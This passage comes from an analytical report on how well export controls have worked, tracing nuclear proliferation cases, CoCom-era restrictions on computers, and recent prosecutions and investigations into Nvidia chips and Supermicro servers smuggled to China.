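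The CIA also misjudged Iraq because it was watching for the wrong import. In 1983 it saw no identifiable weapons programme there, and thought that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s depended critically on another country supplying a large reactor. Iraq was pursuing enrichment, which needed no reactor. A supplier who blocks one route to a bomb may push a country onto another route that nobody is watching.

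### Counting years of delay

Direct estimates of how many years controls added to a weapons programme are hard to find, but old American forecasts provide a baseline. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study in which the company Union Carbide estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would take about five years to produce highly enriched uranium with centrifuges, and an intermediate country such as Brazil about six. These are estimates of how long the work takes, and subtracting them from a programme's actual length would also attribute to controls the delays caused by broken rotors and badly run laboratories.

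Kroenig's results are also hard to convert into years. If a programme had an expected wait of 40 years and help made success 4.4 times as likely in each year, the expected wait would fall to about nine years. This assumes that the yearly chance of success stays constant and that the whole effect is causal. At the bottom of Kroenig's range, the wait would fall only to about 36 years. Kemp's figures suggest that accepting foreign technology delayed Pakistan by four years, but they do not measure the effect of withholding it.

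### Why so few countries have the bomb

By 2006, ten countries had built nuclear weapons, counting the nine in Kroenig's data and North Korea. Twice as many had developed centrifuges. Miller lists 28 countries that built, began building or inherited power reactors but did not pursue a weapon before 2010. Even Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who argued that more nuclear-armed states could make the world safer, called the spread of nuclear weapons "glacial".

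Several factors other than export controls could also explain this. In Kroenig's main model, countries allied with a nuclear-armed state were about a sixth as likely to get the bomb as those without such an alliance, though the estimate is uncertain. Members of the NPT were also less likely to get one, but selection is a problem here too, since a country with no interest in nuclear weapons loses little by signing. Montgomery adds that Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany looked into nuclear weapons but apparently never had a strong enough reason to continue.

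Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges but did not build a bomb, so a lack of centrifuge technology cannot be what stopped them. Kemp thinks most such countries valued their economic and security ties more than a weapon they had no urgent need for. Egypt and Iraq did want a bomb. The Soviet Union and China both refused to give Egypt sensitive help, and it never built one. Iraq obtained a good deal of help but had not built one by 1991 either. The refusals may have made a difference for Egypt, but Iraq's experience shows that Egypt might have failed even with a supplier.

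Even a careful comparison cannot separate the effect of supply controls from the effect of motive in South Korea and Taiwan. During the 1970s the United States opposed sales of reprocessing technology to both countries, and both depended on American protection. US pressure made reprocessing plants harder to buy, but it also made seeking them riskier, because doing so could jeopardize that protection.

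## Earlier controls on computers: evidence from archives and official inquiries

The Soviet Union's efforts to get Western computers are unusually well documented because an engineer from the KGB's technology directorate, code-named Farewell, gave the West documents on what Soviet weapons makers had asked for and what they had received.

Computers are the closest historical parallel to AI chips. Both have huge civilian markets and improve every year, and governments have restricted both partly because fast calculation helps in designing weapons.

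### CoCom and the Soviet shopping list

CoCom's members met regularly in Paris to agree on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. A member could ask for an exception if it could show that an item had lost its military value or that an army was unlikely to use it. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review), Lind and Mastanduno (2025) judge that the system worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the list was narrow. As relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, exceptions rose to thousands a year. One let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union aim its missiles more accurately.

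According to Galeev and Sastry, the United States was the only CoCom member that controlled re-exports. Goods could therefore move on through countries outside the group. In the summer of 1986, about $11 million worth of specialised computers and related equipment went through Austria to East Germany, and US officials thought the equipment had probably gone on to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1986) that nobody had broken a law.

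The Soviet Union ran two acquisition programmes, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense described in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). In the first, a commission collected requests from 12 industries for documents and single samples, and passed them to the KGB, military intelligence and the East European services. In the second, the foreign trade ministry and intelligence officers bought production equipment in bulk, often through private traders who falsified licences or set up front companies. American officials had identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. Much of the collecting did not require spies, because about 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents acquired each year were unclassified.

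Soviet engineers wanted the samples so they could copy them. Their Ryad computers copied the design of the IBM 370, and their version of an Intel microprocessor kept the equivalent American part number. The second programme brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment over about ten years. The Office of the Secretary of Defense concluded that this equipment was largely why the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

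In the early 1980s Soviet industries made more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors at least partly met about a third of them. The American analysts took this as a strong sign that export controls and counterintelligence were having an effect. That is plausible, but a request can also fail because the item costs too much or has low priority, and the unmet requests stayed on the list. Requests also grew by about 15 per cent a year, so the industries evidently still expected results.

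### Seven VAX computers

In 1983 Richard Mueller, a West German trader who had been supplying the Soviet Union since the early 1970s, tried to send it seven VAXes, powerful minicomputers from Digital Equipment Corporation, a Massachusetts company. The United States had blacklisted him in 1981, but he operated through dummy companies and at one time had more than 75 firms in six countries.

A New York company legally shipped the computers to an affiliate in South Africa, according to a 1984 New York Times report, *U.S. Fines Digital $1.5 Million*. The diversion began when they left South Africa by sea for northern Europe. American officials warned their West German colleagues one day before the container ship Elgaren was due in Hamburg for a seven-hour stop. A judge refused a search warrant for lack of evidence, but an appeals panel reversed the decision as the ship's departure approached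 (Time, *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg*). Customs officers detained the equipment on 9 November, according to US Treasury Secretary Donald Regan's (1983) *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg*, the West German finance minister.

Other crates had travelled on to the Swedish port of Helsingborg. An hour before they were due to leave, Swedish authorities held them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*, which described the cargo as a complete missile guidance system. But the Office of the Secretary of Defense later said the Soviets were interested in VAX machines because they were useful for designing and making microchips.

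The interception depended on a tip-off and nearly failed. Mueller had bought two other VAX computers between 1981 and 1983 from Digital's West German subsidiary, through a company he controlled. Time reported that officials assumed these had reached the Soviet Union but could not prove it. Galeev and Sastry write that the 1983 diversion directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design, but that is hard to reconcile with the seizures. Mueller's earlier deliveries, worth at least several tens of millions of dollars, are more likely to have helped.

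The Defense Department obtained the seized computers and traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences. The sign at the new computer centre read "This Center is dedicated to the KGB, which funded this project", according to Tech Monitor.

### Weapons laboratories as customers

After the Cold War, Russia openly asked for American computers. *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes talks about supplying them to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories to help maintain existing warheads under a ban on test explosions. The US government returned several licence applications without approving or refusing them, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1997).

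Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories got American computers despite export controls. Silicon Graphics, a Californian company, sold four to Chelyabinsk-70, one of the country's two main warhead design centres, through a Moscow distributor without applying for a licence. A vice president said the company did not know Chelyabinsk was a nuclear site (Wisconsin Project, *Russia's Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*). In 1995, however, the Commerce Department had published a guide for exporters that listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". Russia's atomic energy minister had boasted publicly about the purchases, and the company later admitted "errors in judgment" (The Christian Science Monitor, *Of Supercomputers And National Security*).

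The other design centre, Arzamas-16, obtained 17 IBM computers according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), or 16 according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, which McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) wrote for the Congressional Research Service. GAO reports that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the US government demanded the computers back, but after two years of talks settled for their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

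In a similar sale in 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer, without a licence, to a weapons research institute in Changsha run by the Chinese military. This time, the computer was back in the United States by the end of November.

In January 1996, the United States loosened its export rules so that companies could sell quite powerful computers to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a licence. Sales to military buyers needed a licence at a lower level of computing power. Exporters had to decide whether a buyer was civilian or military, and some officials and companies told GAO that the industry lacked the information to do this, especially in China. The number of licences approved fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

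In late 1997 Congress required companies to notify the Commerce Department before such sales, and required the department to inspect every computer afterwards. An inspector could confirm that the computer was in the right building, but not what it was calculating. China allowed no inspections until it agreed to them in June 1998. By January 2002 about 700 computers were awaiting inspection, including some that were no longer fast enough to need controlling.

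A US Energy Department study in 1998 examined what such computers would add to a nuclear programme. It found that the benefit depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on good data from real nuclear tests. China stood to gain most. Russia, which had tested extensively, would gain less, mainly confidence that its existing warheads still worked. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple bomb, for which personal computers were adequate. The sales to Russian laboratories were clear violations, but their military effect was therefore probably modest.

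### The moving threshold

American regulators used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to decide which computers needed a licence. MTOPS measures the processors' maximum speed, which real programs seldom reach. Computers improved so quickly that any fixed threshold soon covered ordinary office equipment, so the government kept raising the threshold. The thresholds below come from McLoughlin and Fergusson.

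| Year | Level above which a civilian buyer in Russia or China needed a licensed sale (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 (announced) | 12,300 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The licensing limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. In 1996 a Russian weapons laboratory needed a licence for any computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

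Raising the limit was inevitable, but officials disagreed about how fast to raise it. The 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers of up to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. GAO found no data or analysis behind this conclusion. It thought Russia and China could not easily buy unrestricted computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere, because American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad and the main foreign competitors, in Japan and Germany, worked under similar controls. The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War test and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO asked for the research behind the second claim but received none.

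GAO had better evidence about the market in 1998, but the Stanford researchers were right about how it would change. In December 2000, GAO itself called the control system ineffective and recommended abandoning MTOPS.

Part of the problem was clustering, or linking ordinary computers so that each works on a piece of one task. Suppose a Chinese institute in 1996 had bought 20 machines of 1,900 MTOPS each. None would have needed a licence, even for a military buyer, but together they would have had a theoretical capacity of 38,000 MTOPS, more than five times the civilian limit. Their usable capacity would have been lower, because linked computers spend time waiting for one another's results. Buyers could also add processors to some machines after delivery without the manufacturer knowing.

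In 1998, American agencies gave the General Accounting Office no evidence that any country of concern had broken the rules by upgrading an exported computer. In 1999, a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were linking less powerful machines into clusters. Regulators considered restricting the fast network equipment that connects these machines, but critics pointed out that much of it was cheap and available from other countries.

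### Why the Soviet Union fell behind

Lind and Mastanduno use CoCom's history to argue that American controls on China will probably weaken over time. They expect the list of restricted goods to grow, as CoCom's did, because civilian technology also strengthens armies and politicians like to respond to each crisis with new restrictions. In the 1980s, for example, the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

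A longer control list costs suppliers more trade and gives them more reason to defect. Toshiba Machine refused Soviet requests for its milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed its sanctions on European companies, and European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions. CoCom's members shared an enemy and traded little with it, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

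The most important claim is that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed but still fell behind, mainly because of its own economy. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process could make them miss one. The chemical industry is a useful test because Western companies sold it equipment directly. The economist Philip Hanson found that the industry remained dependent on imports and did not learn from them how to build its own plants.

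But dependence on foreign suppliers also makes a country easier to hurt by cutting off supplies. In 1982 federal agents in California seized an image-processing system that had been exported illegally through Britain, after the Soviet Union sent it back for repairs (The Christian Science Monitor, *Soviet computer device seized on return to US*). A legal buyer could have called an engineer instead of shipping the system back. Copying was so slow that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western factory, the West had usually moved to newer technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to get harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the manufacturing process.

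Stealing technology to evade the controls also seems to have been expensive. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union set aside about half a billion roubles a year to acquire samples and documents, and its industries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years to 1980. These figures cannot be used to calculate a profit or loss, because some of the money may not have been spent and the savings cover only some of the acquisitions.

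Hanson concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power, and Lind and Mastanduno accept that controls plausibly contributed to the Western lead. Galeev and Sastry go further and say that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". They disagree mostly about how much of the Soviet lag to attribute to the controls, and the available numbers cannot settle it. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The department's later paper put the mid-1970s lead in microelectronics at 10–12 years. At least one of these estimates is badly wrong, unless they measured different things.

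The lag also outlasted CoCom. In 1998, four years after it closed, observers cited by GAO thought Russia was still three to ten years behind the West in developing computers. Removing the controls was therefore not enough to close the gap. The earlier controls may still have made a difference, because Russia was short of money and customers by then, which could explain why the lag persisted.

Lind and Mastanduno think China will get more out of leaked technology than the Soviet Union did, because its companies compete abroad and have already mastered imported technology in solar panels and batteries. This is a good reason not to expect China to lag as far behind as the Soviet Union did. They also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, and cite the AI company DeepSeek, which trained a strong model on fewer and less advanced chips than its American rivals used. The DeepSeek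 example is weaker evidence, because a company that does well with few chips might have done better with more.

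## AI chips: evidence from prosecutions, investigations and trade records

Most of what the public knows about smuggled AI chips comes from American criminal cases, and many of those are unfinished. An indictment contains accusations that a grand jury approved after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is better evidence, but only against the person who entered it. The defence can challenge the evidence at trial, but the biggest of these cases had not gone to trial by early December 2026. The dollar figures can exceed the value of what arrived, because prosecutors sometimes also count what a suspect bought or tried to send.

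### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025 federal prosecutors in Houston announced that Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a smuggling network. Investigators had seized more than $50 million worth of AI chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million from China allegedly helped pay for them.

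Hsu's plea establishes that he smuggled chips, but not how many reached China. The $160 million total includes attempted exports, and prosecutors did not say how much of the seized stock it includes. In January 2026, a month before Hsu's sentencing date, the US government began to consider H200 sales to China case by case. This did not make his exports legal, because he had no licence for any of them.

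Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with conspiring separately with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm and a Chinese AI company. Gong's associates allegedly used stand-in buyers, who said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, allegedly found people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Both men were in custody when prosecutors announced the operation.

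The stand-in buyers falsely described sales that would have needed no licence. Licensing officers therefore had no application to examine, and only the sellers were in a position to doubt the story.

### The Supermicro servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. Servers are the computers that hold AI chips in data centres, and these were made by the Californian company Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer from there. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants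 and the buyer's executives allegedly wrote false records to convince Supermicro's compliance staff that the buyer was the end user.

The Southeast Asian company in the case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors have tied a smaller sum to particular weeks, alleging that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They plainly believe that much of the rest also went to China. A revised indictment in December 2026 describes a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

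The revised indictment added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao. The defendants' positions now differ a good deal.

| Person | Alleged role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder of Supermicro | Directed the front company's orders | Has pleaded not guilty and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Arranged orders with brokers who had customers in China | Fugitive |
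| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, broker | Staged fake servers for an inspection | Pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
| Shuwei "Sam" Shao, owner of a Chinese electronics company | Financed purchases and coordinated shipments to China | Fugitive |

Sun admitted four offences, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is the best evidence so far that the diversion happened, because it comes from someone inside the scheme. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. Sun will not be sentenced until September 2027, so if he testifies against Liaw, the defence can argue that he hopes for a shorter sentence. Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to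 March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), the indictment alleges that some of the company's compliance staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases and that Liaw, a board member, pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". If that is true, the company's checks were working to some extent, but Liaw was pushing against them.

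Two smaller cases were still only accusations when prosecutors announced them. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) names him as Greg Lui and dates the exports to 2023 and 2024. In March 2026 prosecutors had charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). The allegation leaves open whether they got any chips.

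### What the inspectors saw

The Supermicro case includes an unusually clear account of how an end-use check can be deceived. Prosecutors allege that by August 2025 the real servers had left for China and Supermicro's auditors were coming to count them, so the defendants had thousands of non-working replicas placed in the warehouses where the front company was supposed to be keeping its stock. Some of the replicas were later reused for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker moving labels and serial-number stickers onto them beforehand. According to AsiaOne, the indictment dates this to December 2025 and alleges that Sun also lied to the visiting officer.

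An officer who counted boxes and checked serial numbers against a list might well have rated such a visit favourable. Asking to see a few machines running would have been a harder test, because the replicas did not work.

Most of these methods resemble those used by Khan's middlemen. A firm in a third country claims to be the end user, the goods pass through a trading hub, and false labels or papers make them look harmless. Southeast Asia now plays much the same role as Dubai did for Khan. The replica servers have less precedent in the Khan case, because companies in Turkey and South Africa could buy for his network with almost no checks on end use and didn't need to stage anything for inspectors. Smugglers have since acquired thousands of fake servers, which suggests that inspections had become enough of an obstacle to be worth spending money to get around.

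AI servers also arrive finished, unlike the centrifuge parts that Libya received and could not assemble. Server buyers still need electricity, cooling and engineers who can make thousands of chips work together, but China's large technology companies have all of these.

### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg and The New York Times have reported that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, bringing in $4.6 billion worth between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks through public records. Trade data point to about 136,000 imported processors, but counts at its sites account for only about 86,000.

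The two import figures are consistent, since they imply an average price of about $34,000 per processor. The gap of some 50,000 processors, more than a third of the total, could have several causes. Some may have gone to China. Others may have been in storage, in transit or at sites that nobody had counted, and Megaspeed may have resold some lawfully. Trade data can also count a processor twice if it enters Singapore and then Malaysia. A gap this large is a good reason to send inspectors, but it is not enough evidence to count 50,000 chips as smuggled.

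In November 2026 the US Commerce and Justice Departments took the unusual step of describing an ongoing investigation, into Megaspeed. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Commerce opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The visit evidently did not end American officials' suspicions, because the Justice Department afterwards took the lead in a criminal investigation.

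A week before that statement, The New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). Both accounts may be true, because Commerce could have stopped its own work before or when the Justice Department took over, but they give very different impressions of how hard the government was trying in 2025.

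### What Singapore investigated

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, for possible false declarations about server purchases. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), no other country had requested the investigation, and Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it objects to companies using its good name to evade them dishonestly.

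The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the suspected false declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They warned her, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations into Megaspeed and six other people continue.

The police investigated whether someone had broken Singaporean law by making a false declaration, so their finding does not rule out that chips reached China in breach of American law. They also had little evidence from abroad. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore asked for information about Supermicro in 2025 and had received little by November 2026. The two governments have agreed to keep discussing the case.

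### Contracts with Chinese companies

Internal records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed worked closely with Chinese customers. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the total value of the deals at US$13.3 billion, including transactions with a subsidiary of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies.

The $13.3 billion total is nearly three times the reported value of Megaspeed's imports, but it is not the value of chips delivered. According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the records cover 2024 and 2025 and mix contracts with deposits, loans and linked transactions. Some agreements are for computing capacity as far ahead as 2028. About $300 million consists of cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia.

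A Chinese customer does not prove diversion either, because until the American rule of November 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without breaking US law. If Alibaba's subsidiary was paying for access to machines that stayed in Malaysia, the arrangement was probably legal at the time, but it was illegal if the machines went to China without a licence. The same contract could be used in either case, so telling them apart requires checking where the servers are.

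### The hearings and indictment of December 2026

Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two committees of the House of Representatives on 2 December 2026 that its review of the company "did not find any red flags". Megaspeed's lack of revenue and its ownership structure had not concerned Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). A front company can look the same as a new company with rich backers, so a supplier of restricted chips had good reason to ask more questions.

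Teter said he put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after it refused to let Nvidia check its sites in Malaysia. Nvidia did not tell the US government about the decision. Teter said he still does not know of any diversion by Megaspeed, and that Nvidia cannot track its chips after sale any more than Dell can track its laptops or Toyota its trucks. The comparison is not very persuasive, because Megaspeed was one customer buying billions of dollars' worth of equipment for a few data centres, while Toyota sells millions of vehicles to ordinary drivers.

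The date of the listing is also somewhat uncertain. The US government puts it in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) reports that Teter described a halt in October. These may have been separate steps. Supermicro says it had already blocked Megaspeed that February.

That same week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Lawmakers also had reason to question him because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, whom some American officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. The relationship is relevant to diversion only if it affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said that the Justice Department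 has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

On 8 December prosecutors unsealed the revised Supermicro indictment. They allege that the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). According to Gulf News, the indictment accuses Megaspeed of helping to divert Nvidia technology while posing as a lawful cloud business. Shao allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times (*US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

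Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, and the indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. The company says that it conducts "legitimate and lawful business", has procedures for complying with American export rules and is investigating internally. The $2.5 billion in the indictment is the value of the whole alleged scheme, which had other customers, so it is not an estimate of Megaspeed's share. The case against the company is much stronger than it was a month earlier, when it rested mainly on a gap in the import figures. But it still consists of allegations, and the man said to connect Megaspeed to the shipments is out of reach of American courts.

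### Tenders and shipping records

C4ADS tried to find smuggled chips without subpoenas or informants. It searched Chinese government records for purchases by universities and research institutions, and Southeast Asian trade data for shipments that continued to China. It counted only chips named in the documents.

Researchers found that Chinese universities and research institutions acquired at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The chips were usually a small item in a contract worth millions, and the suppliers were companies without credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. In trade data, the researchers also found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.

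These are small numbers. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip, and at that price an average shipment would have held about nine chips. Prosecutors allege that in about three weeks the Supermicro defendants diverted goods worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, and the comparison suggests how much a search of this kind can miss. A search for Nvidia's product names will not find servers that smugglers describe as computer parts or pack in unmarked boxes.

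The study is still useful because its evidence is independent of the prosecutors'. University purchase records come from the buyer's side of the trade, which American courts seldom see. These records do not always show a violation, because a Chinese dealer could have imported some older chips before the controls covered them and sold them years later. A large price premium would suggest that the controls were making chips scarce, but the study's average price covers several models, so it cannot show whether the universities paid a premium.

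### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

The largest known leak may have been of TSMC-made silicon to Huawei, rather than of smuggled Nvidia products. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. American rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020.

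TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The Commerce Department put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and Reuters reported that April that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Blacklisting is an administrative decision, so the government does not have to prove its case to a jury. The physical evidence is strong on where the die came from but weaker on what the people who ordered it knew at the time.

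Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of these dies for Huawei through shell companies. The officials' evidence is not public, but the figure is consistent with Galeev and Sastry's remark about millions of chips. If it is right, one deception at the chokepoint got Huawei far more chips than Megaspeed imported, though each Huawei processor is much weaker than an H100.

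The method was simpler than smuggling servers. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs and legally ships them to China every day, so nobody had to hide a finished product from customs. To catch the order, TSMC's staff would have had to recognise from the design that a small company was ordering an unusually large AI processor. They were well placed to do that, unlike a freight agent handling a sealed box.

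### Chipmaking machines and know-how

A country that can make its own AI chips does not need to smuggle them, so the United States and its allies also control exports of the machines that make them. Applied Materials, an American company, makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Since December 2020, exporters have needed a licence to send American equipment to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Applied Materials sent SMIC implanters worth about $126 million without a licence in 2021 and 2022, through its South Korean subsidiary. In February 2026 the company agreed to pay about $252 million to settle the case.

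In this leak, the manufacturer knew where the machines were going, and there was no front company or false customer. The dispute was about whether sending the machines through Korea took them outside American rules. The case resembles Silicon Graphics' sales to a Russian weapons laboratory more than the Supermicro case. It also ended in a settlement, which tests the evidence less than a trial would.

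One case about stolen know-how has gone to a jury. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, sued XTAL, a Californian firm founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary. In November 2018 the jury found that XTAL had taken trade secrets about software for designing the printing process, and awarded ASML $223 million. ASML later linked XTAL to a company in Beijing. The verdict establishes the theft, but the case was a civil one about commercial secrets and predates the AI chip controls. It also gives little evidence of how much the software helped anyone in China make chips.

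Machines and know-how matter for longer than a shipment of chips because a customer that can make its own parts no longer depends on the next delivery. Libya's order from the Khan network included a machine shop for the same reason. But an ion implanter is one of many machines in a chip factory, and SMIC still needs all the others.

### Who is missing from the files

Chinese customers hardly appear in American court records. Prosecutors can arrest a broker in California or a company founder visiting an office, but Shao and Chang remain free, and the final buyers of the servers are mostly unnamed. The records therefore give a fairly good account of how the chips left but contain little about how they were used. They don't show whether $510 million worth of servers trained a leading model, ran a shopping website or sat in a warehouse waiting for parts. Wreckage from Ukraine is better evidence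 of what electronics contribute to missile capability than any indictment so far is of what chips contribute to AI capability.

Court records also cover only the schemes that somebody noticed. The cases look alike, with Southeast Asian buyers and false papers, but that may be partly because investigators have learned to look for Southeast Asian buyers. Estimates of total smuggling have to start from other data, such as production and sales.

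Dollar values are also an unreliable measure of computing power. A server's price includes memory, networking and the dealer's margin, and a newer chip may do several times as much work as an older one for less than twice the price. Two cases worth $300 million each could therefore involve very different amounts of computing power.

Finally, cases become public months or years after the exports they concern. Lui's alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, and agents arrested him in October 2026. Hsu's continued until May 2025 and became public that December. The burst of prosecutions in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about how well the controls worked one to three years earlier. It could reflect more smuggling in those years or more investigators since.

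## AI chips: estimates of how many were smuggled and what they added

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he believes smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never said so in public before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported that Nvidia had earlier dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket". Smuggled chips may be a small share of Nvidia's sales, but Epoch AI estimates that they make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's.

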